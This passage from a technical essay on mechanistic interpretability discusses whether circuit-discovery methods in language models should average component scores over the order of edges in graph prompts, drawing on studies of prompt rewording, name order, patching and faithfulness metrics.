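| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This roughly holds for the averages (71% and 67% for Qwen, 59% and 56% for Gemma), but individual tasks vary widely in both directions. The resampling baseline is also a little too lenient, because circuits found on half the data are noisier. Rewording might have a clearer effect when compared with full-sized samples.

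Renaming the labels reduced the average overlap to 43% for Qwen and 41% for Gemma. A small change to the parts that structure a prompt can therefore matter more than rewriting a whole instruction. In an edge list, brackets and separators play a similar role, and they stay the same when only the edge order changes.

The researchers also changed the requested answer from a 1-to-5 rating to a category such as yes or no. The circuits for the two formats shared components in the middle and later layers but had separate branches near the output. To test the shared part, they recorded its activations on a prompt that called for the top rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that called for a negative answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. For Gemma 3 27B, it changed the answer in 97% of cases on one task but in no more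 than about 5% on the other four. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the output branches, though they acknowledge that the shared activations could also depend on the format.

### When the search misses a good circuit

Circuits can also differ because the search failed on one of the prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They also searched on paraphrases of the question, tested every resulting circuit on the original question, and kept the best. A circuit found on a paraphrase often explained the original answer better than the circuit found on the original question.

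On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the best circuits reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 (1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference exactly) with 1.3% of the connections in Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits found using only the original question needed about 52% of the connections to reach the same score. Averaging the importance scores over the question and its paraphrases was no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the scores of connections that matter only for the original question.

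Choosing the best of several circuits can never lower the score, so some of the improvement could be luck. To address this, the researchers compared circuits of at most 500 connections in GPT-2 small. For one question, all the circuits shared 66 connections. Random circuits would share almost none, so the circuits they compared appear to be variants of one mechanism, at least for this question.

The arithmetic experiments are closer to edge order because their "paraphrases" present the same numbers in a different order. Here too, selecting the best circuit beat using only the original question, so in at least some cases a circuit found under one order explained an answer given under another. These experiments don't measure how often this happens or whether the model works the same way under both orders.

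### Swapping two names

The closest analogy to edge order is the order of names in the sentences studied by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. As in the sentence about John and Mary, the model has to name the recipient. The recipient comes first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The dataset combined both name orders with 15 kinds of wording.

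Their method traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching. For each attention head, it identifies the earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token, and the signals they sent. The researchers then grouped the circuits by their Jaccard overlap, counting a connection as shared only if it also carried the same kind of signal.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters that mostly followed the wording. So even for the same task, whether order matters more than wording depends on the model. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language.

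Franco and colleagues also found that one late-layer head in GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name to the output under both orders, but that very different signals guide it. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair, and the late head responds to this mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would identify the wrong person, and the late head responds to more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions as suggestive, but the finding that the signals differ doesn't depend on them.

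The study did not test whether a circuit found under one name order works under the other. Even a successful transfer would leave some doubt about whether the model uses the same mechanism for both orders, because a standard transfer test keeps or removes whole connections, and the same connections could carry either signal.

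## Whether to average circuits over edge orders or count the order as part of the mechanism

In GPT-2 small, one late-layer head produces the recipient's name under both name orders, but it relies on different signals in each. Researchers could count this as one circuit or two, and they face the same choice with edge lists. By default, most circuit search methods score every connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. If the edges in each prompt are in random order, this averages over edge orders as well as graphs. Unlike averaging a model's outputs, averaging these scores changes only the description of the model.

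### The argument for averaging

1. The task concerns graphs, so the correct answer depends only on the graph and the question.
2. The edge order is arbitrary. Whoever wrote the prompt could have used any of the m! orders.
3. A circuit should explain how the model performs the task, not how it handles one way of writing the task down.
4. Therefore, any part of a component's score that depends on the order is noise, and researchers should average it out.

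The first two premises are about the task, but the conclusion is about the model. An order can be arbitrary for the task and still systematically affect the model's computation. If a head always favours whichever branch comes first, that effect is not noise.

Researchers routinely average circuits over the graphs in a sample, which are also arbitrary, and this can be used to defend averaging over edge orders. But averaging over graphs is only safe if the model processes them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual procedure doesn't check this.

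The argument works best for graph neural networks, which have no token order. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, adapted circuit search to these networks. They trained one with two rounds of updates to compute shortest distances from a start node. A standard method for this, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates each node's estimated distance d by

d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

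where w(u, v) is the length of the edge. Because all nodes share the same weights, each connection gets one score per node. He and colleagues average these scores over the nodes and then over the graphs.

The search found a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240, the smallest that theory allows for this algorithm. Its test error was 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the whole network. Removing these connections raised the error above 21,000. Edge order has no effect in this network, so averaging over orders cannot hide one. The result shows what a circuit can look like when invariance to edge order is built in, but it is not evidence that order effects in a transformer are noise.

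### The argument for counting the order

1. The model receives tokens at positions, and its activations depend on both.
2. A circuit is a claim about a computation that the model performs.
3. If the model processes two orders differently, the average of the two computations may match neither.
4. Therefore, a circuit averaged over orders may describe a computation that no prompt runs.

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with the third premise. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, cite the finding that averaging measurements from cells of one type can produce a model that doesn't behave like the target cells.

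An experiment by Rai and colleagues shows that a faithfulness test may not expose a misleading average. They mixed two tasks in equal parts, addition and "entity binding", in which the model must name the contents of a box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5% of connections. On their faithfulness scale, a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches a model with every component overwritten.

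| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. It therefore looks like two mechanisms combined. Two edge orders differ much less than these two tasks, so the result doesn't show that circuits for edge lists are mixtures. But it does show that high faithfulness on shuffled lists can't rule out a mixture.

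Counting the order as part of the mechanism doesn't require a separate circuit for each order, which answers another objection, that there would be far too many circuits. A tree with 15 edges has 1.3 trillion edge orders, so separate circuits would explain nothing, but a single rule can take account of order in every case. "Copy the node from the preceding token" is one such rule. Another is "store node 6 in this register token if it has already appeared", although what the register stores depends on the order.

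A difference in connections is also not enough to establish the third premise, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found such differences without evidence of different computations.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the circuit should explain. Wu and Barez distinguish circuits for a general capability from circuits that explain one answer. An average over orders can show which components a model relies on to find paths in typical prompts, but it may not explain why the model chose the dead end in one particular list. The two arguments conflict only if someone presents the average as *the* mechanism.

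### What averaging does to the scores

The following numbers are invented. In the running example, the edge (a, b) comes before the dead end (a, c) in 12 of the 24 orders and after it in the other 12. Suppose that four heads have these effects on the logit difference between b and c, with positive numbers favouring the correct answer, b:

| Head | (a, b) before (a, c) | (a, c) before (a, b) | Average |
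|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Averaging ranks head 3 first, although in each order some other head has a larger effect. If we exclude head 4 and assume that the other heads' effects are additive, they total 1.6 in each order. Head 3 alone accounts for 38% of that total, while whichever of heads 1 and 2 has the larger effect in that order accounts for 63%. A circuit with all three heads accounts for 100%, but no prompt uses all three.

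The ranking is correct for someone who can disable only one head and doesn't know the edge order, because disabling head 3 does the most damage on average.

Head 4 is a worse case. It behaves like a head that favours the branch listed first, which helps in half the orders and hurts in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The search therefore discards a head that could make the model's answer depend on edge order, which is the component most important to find in a study of edge-order sensitivity.

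Researchers can avoid this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging. If I is a component's effect on one pair of prompts, the two options are

|mean of I| and mean of |I|

For head 4, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.8. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution by the first formula but uses the second in its fast approximation, to reduce cancellation. He et al. average first. The second formula has drawbacks too, because it can't distinguish head 4 from a head that always helps by 0.8. It also never averages out noise, so a head with no real effect and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would score about 0.08. Reporting both the mean and the spread would avoid these problems.

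The same thing can happen within a single prompt, because many methods sum a connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two resulting errors. Effects with opposite signs cancel, and small effects at many positions add up to a large score. For example, a connection with an effect of 0.2 at each of eight positions scores 1.6, higher than a connection with an effect of 1.0 at the one position that matters.

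To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient, with and without cancellation across positions. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different samples of prompts. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

### Variance between graphs and between orders

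Before deciding whether to average, researchers could measure how much a component's score depends on edge order. Let S(g, π) be its score on graph g with the edges in order π. The total variance has two parts:

Var(S) = variance between the graphs' average scores + average variance between orders of one graph

The two invented heads below have the same four scores, arranged differently.

| | Graph 1, two orders | Graph 2, two orders | Mean | Variance between graphs | Variance between orders |
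|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Head B | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Edge order accounts for 10% of the variance for head A and 90% for head B. Averaging over orders therefore removes little of the variation in A but most of the variation in B.

Researchers need at least two edge orders per graph to separate the variance between graphs from the variance between orders. With K random orders per graph, chance differences between the orders increase the variance of the graphs' averages by the order variance divided by K. If the order variance is 0.09 and K is 2, the researcher has to subtract 0.045 from the variance of the averages to estimate the variance between graphs.

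There is a trade-off with precision. For N graphs with K random orders each, the squared standard error of the mean score is

(variance between graphs)/N + (variance between orders)/(NK)

If the total number of prompts NK (N graphs with K edge orders each) is fixed, the mean is most precise with one order per graph. But this design can't separate the variance due to edge order from the variance between graphs.

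Edge order may still be part of the mechanism even if the variance between orders is small. If the scores are summed over positions, a head that does the same work at a different token gets the same score. The researcher should therefore also calculate the split for individual positions.

### One circuit per class of orders

A middle position is to group the edge orders that a model processes alike and find one circuit for each group. In the example with four heads, one group's circuit would include heads 1 and 3, and the other group's would include heads 2 and 3. Head 4 would appear in both circuits, with opposite signs. Each circuit would then describe a computation that the model runs on some prompts.

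Rai and colleagues propose this approach for prompts in general. They represent each prompt by the connections that carry 99% of its total score, cluster the prompts, and search for a circuit in each cluster. Among 136 pairs of prompt variants, they had found seven in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Clustering separated the variants in all seven, but for the remaining pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Clustering can therefore detect large differences between prompts, but may miss subtle ones.

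The classes could also come from a hypothesis, such as whether (a, b) comes before (a, c). Researchers would have to check them separately for each model, because Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 small but by wording in Pythia-160M.

Each class still needs a single description. Franco and colleagues choose the prompt whose circuit has the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster, so the description is a circuit found on an actual prompt, which an average might not be. Li and Subramani instead keep the components that appear in at least a given share of single-prompt circuits. Without classes, this method can still produce a circuit that matches no prompt. If half the prompts have circuits with heads 1 and 3 and the other half have circuits with heads 2 and 3, a threshold above 50% keeps only head 3, and a threshold of 50% or lower keeps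 all three.

Wu and colleagues object to a similar proposal to find circuits for prompt templates instead of tasks. In their view, circuits that depend on the template reveal a shortcoming of current models and of the notion of a task. But even if sensitivity to order is a shortcoming, it is still part of how the model works, and finding separate circuits for different orders could help locate it.

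A stronger reason for caution is that dividing the edge orders into more classes always allows a closer fit. In the extreme case, every order has its own circuit. To justify a division, a researcher should test it on new graphs and show that it does better than a random division into groups of the same sizes.

### Aligning tokens by role

Averaging over different edge orders also requires deciding which tokens to match, because the fourth token may belong to the correct path in one list and to a dead end in another.

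Haklay and colleagues address this problem with schemas, which divide every prompt into spans with the same roles. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for instance, "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" could fill that role. The method scores each connection separately at each position, including attention between positions, then sums the scores within each span or pair of spans and averages over prompts. On a year-completion task, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer connections.

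The choice of spans matters. When a language model designed the schema for the years without being told which tokens were important, it put all four digits of the first year into one span. With that schema, small circuits were less faithful than with one that separated the first two digits from the last two. Similarly, treating a whole edge as one span would hide how the model joins the edge's source and target.

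For an edge list, the roles could be "first edge of the path", "second edge of the path" and so on. But the method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, because the causal mask lets attention run only from later spans to earlier ones.

Shuffled edge lists therefore can't share one schema. Suppose a tree has 15 edges, three of which form a path, and the other 12 all have the same role. The path edges can come in 3! = 6 orders. The other edges can fill any combination of the four gaps before, between and after the path edges, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 patterns, since at least one gap must be filled. All 1.3 trillion edge orders therefore fit into 90 schemas, or six if the method allowed empty spans. These schemas differ in layout, and a model could process many of them in the same way.

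### Patching between two orders of one graph

A more direct test is to patch activations between two edge lists that give the same graph in different orders. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that did this. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) came closest, patching activations in Llama 3.1 8B between prompts based on a grid and on a ring. Those prompts describe different graphs, and the patches affect only the final token, so the experiment doesn't test edge order.

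The running example shows how such a test could work. Suppose that the model has already written s and a, and must now choose between b and c:

- **Order 1:** (s, a), (a, b), (b, t), (a, c)
- **Order 2:** (s, a), (a, c), (b, t), (a, b)

The researcher runs the model on order 2 and saves the activation at the last token of each edge. They then run the model on order 1 and overwrite the activation at the second edge, (a, b), with one of the saved activations. Aligning by edge uses the activation saved for (a, b), which is fourth in order 2. Aligning by position uses the activation saved for the second edge in order 2, which is (a, c).

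| Aligned by edge | Aligned by position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays b | Support for b falls | The activation represents the edge, wherever it is listed |
| Support for b falls | Answer stays b | The activation depends on the place in the list, as in a register token |
| Support for b falls | Support for b falls | The activation combines edge and place, or the patch brought in incompatible information |
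| Answer stays b | Answer stays b | The model doesn't need this activation, or has a backup |

The first outcome would support averaging, provided the researcher matches activations by edge. Under this outcome, reordering the list would move the activations along with their edges, so they would be equivariant rather than invariant. The second outcome would support counting the order as part of the mechanism.

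The researcher should patch only part of the list. Overwriting every token's activation by position at one layer would make the rest of the run the same as for order 2, so the researcher would learn nothing about individual edges.

The causal mask complicates the comparison. In order 2, (a, b) comes last, so its token's representation may contain information from all the other edges. In order 1, it can contain information from only one other edge, (s, a). Patching between positions matched by edge therefore also transfers this extra information. Patching right after the layer that joins an edge's two nodes would reduce the problem. As a control, the researcher could keep (a, b) in the same place and reorder only the edges before it.

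A failed alignment by edge is harder to interpret in models that add position vectors to the input embeddings, because the patch still carries its old position. With rotary encodings, the patched activation gets its new position automatically.

This test examines how the model stores edges. To examine how it looks them up, a researcher could adapt the prompt pairs of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For a graph with four separate edges, one pair would be:

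| | Edge list | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (a, w), (b, x), (c, y), (d, z) | Where does d lead? | z |
| Prompt 2 | (b, x), (a, w), (c, y), (d, z) | Where does a lead? | w |

The researcher copies the final token's activation from prompt 2 into the run on prompt 1, at a layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the activation contains the position "second edge", the model should now answer x. If it contains the name a, the model should answer w. If it contains neither, the answer should stay z. The model would also answer w if the activation already pointed to w, so the researcher would need to change some of the edges too to distinguish this case from a search by name.

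### How the corrupted input affects the result

*Beyond Patching* (2026) advises that a corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one only in the task-relevant feature and keep the same form, length and tokenization. For edge lists, the researcher has to decide whether that feature is the graph or the order of its edges.

| Change to the clean prompt | What a search can find |
|---|---|
| One edge's endpoint, with the order fixed | Components that carry information about the graph |
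| Order of the edges, with the graph fixed | Components that respond to the order |
| Both | A mixture of the two |
| Activations set to zero instead of taken from another prompt | Also components that supply information shared by all prompts, such as token positions |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that which connections count as part of a circuit can depend on how their activations are replaced. They used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the correct computation is known. At each position, it outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positional encoding to an attention head. Replacing its activation with the one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in both, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The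 connection is therefore part of the circuit only under the zeroing method.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit. A researcher who changes only endpoints will find fewer components that depend on edge order, whether or not the model has them, so the result isn't evidence that order is irrelevant.

Changing only the order can instead make the scores unstable, because they are divided by the change in logit difference. If the model answers correctly both times, the logit difference may barely change, for example from 3.0 to 2.9. The researcher could use only pairs in which the answer flips, but the model may be nearly undecided on many of these, and they may not represent how it usually works.

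The problem can arise even without a token order. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained one graph neural network on seven tasks and gave each node a number between 0 and 1 as its position. Two of the tasks are to find the nodes, or the edges, whose removal would disconnect the graph. For these, the corrupted input keeps the graph but omits the node positions. The scores therefore measure how connections respond to losing the positions, although the correct answer depends only on the graph. They note that one could change the graph instead.

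### Testing a circuit on another order

The other main test is to find a circuit with one ordering rule and evaluate it with another. Rule A could list the path's edges in path order, and rule B could list them in reverse, with all other edges in the same places. Let C_A be a circuit found on lists that follow rule A, and C_B one found on lists that follow rule B. If f(C, B) is the faithfulness of circuit C on new lists that follow rule B, the loss due to order is

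f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

The two searches should use different samples of graphs, and the test should use a third. The baseline again comes from repeating the search, this time under rule B. If the two circuits found under rule B score 0.85 and 0.82, a score of 0.81 for C_A would not be evidence that the order matters, but a score of 0.30 would.

The search method, like the measure of overlap, has to stay the same throughout. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, for one task in a Llama model, changing how scores are combined and how activations are replaced reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086.

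Rai and colleagues ran this kind of transfer test on their 136 pairs of variants, from four tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. Most pairs therefore had at least one failure, but 172 of the 272 transfers, counting both directions, succeeded (63%).

Their most relevant variants changed which list item the question was about. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The Jaccard index between circuits was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. If models handle edge lists similarly, moving an important edge from the start of a list to the end could make a circuit much less faithful. Moving it by one position would probably matter much less.

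Overlap was a poor guide to transfer in general. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. For edge orders, the combinations would have these implications:

| Overlap between orders, compared with repeated searches | Transfer between orders | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Succeeds | One circuit is enough at this level of detail |
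| Lower | Succeeds | The search chose among interchangeable connections |
| Lower | Fails in one direction | One circuit may include the other's mechanism, or the two may partly overlap |
| Lower | Fails in both directions | The model probably uses different mechanisms, which supports separate circuits |
| Similar | Fails | A few connections may matter a great deal, or the model may use the same ones differently |

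Even after a successful transfer, patching between orders would still be useful, because it could detect different signals in the same connections.

Average faithfulness can also hide failures under particular orders. Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known GPT-2 small circuit for naming the recipient, which reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and it did better when the recipient's name came second. A study of edge lists should therefore report how much faithfulness varies across orders of the same graph, including the worst cases.
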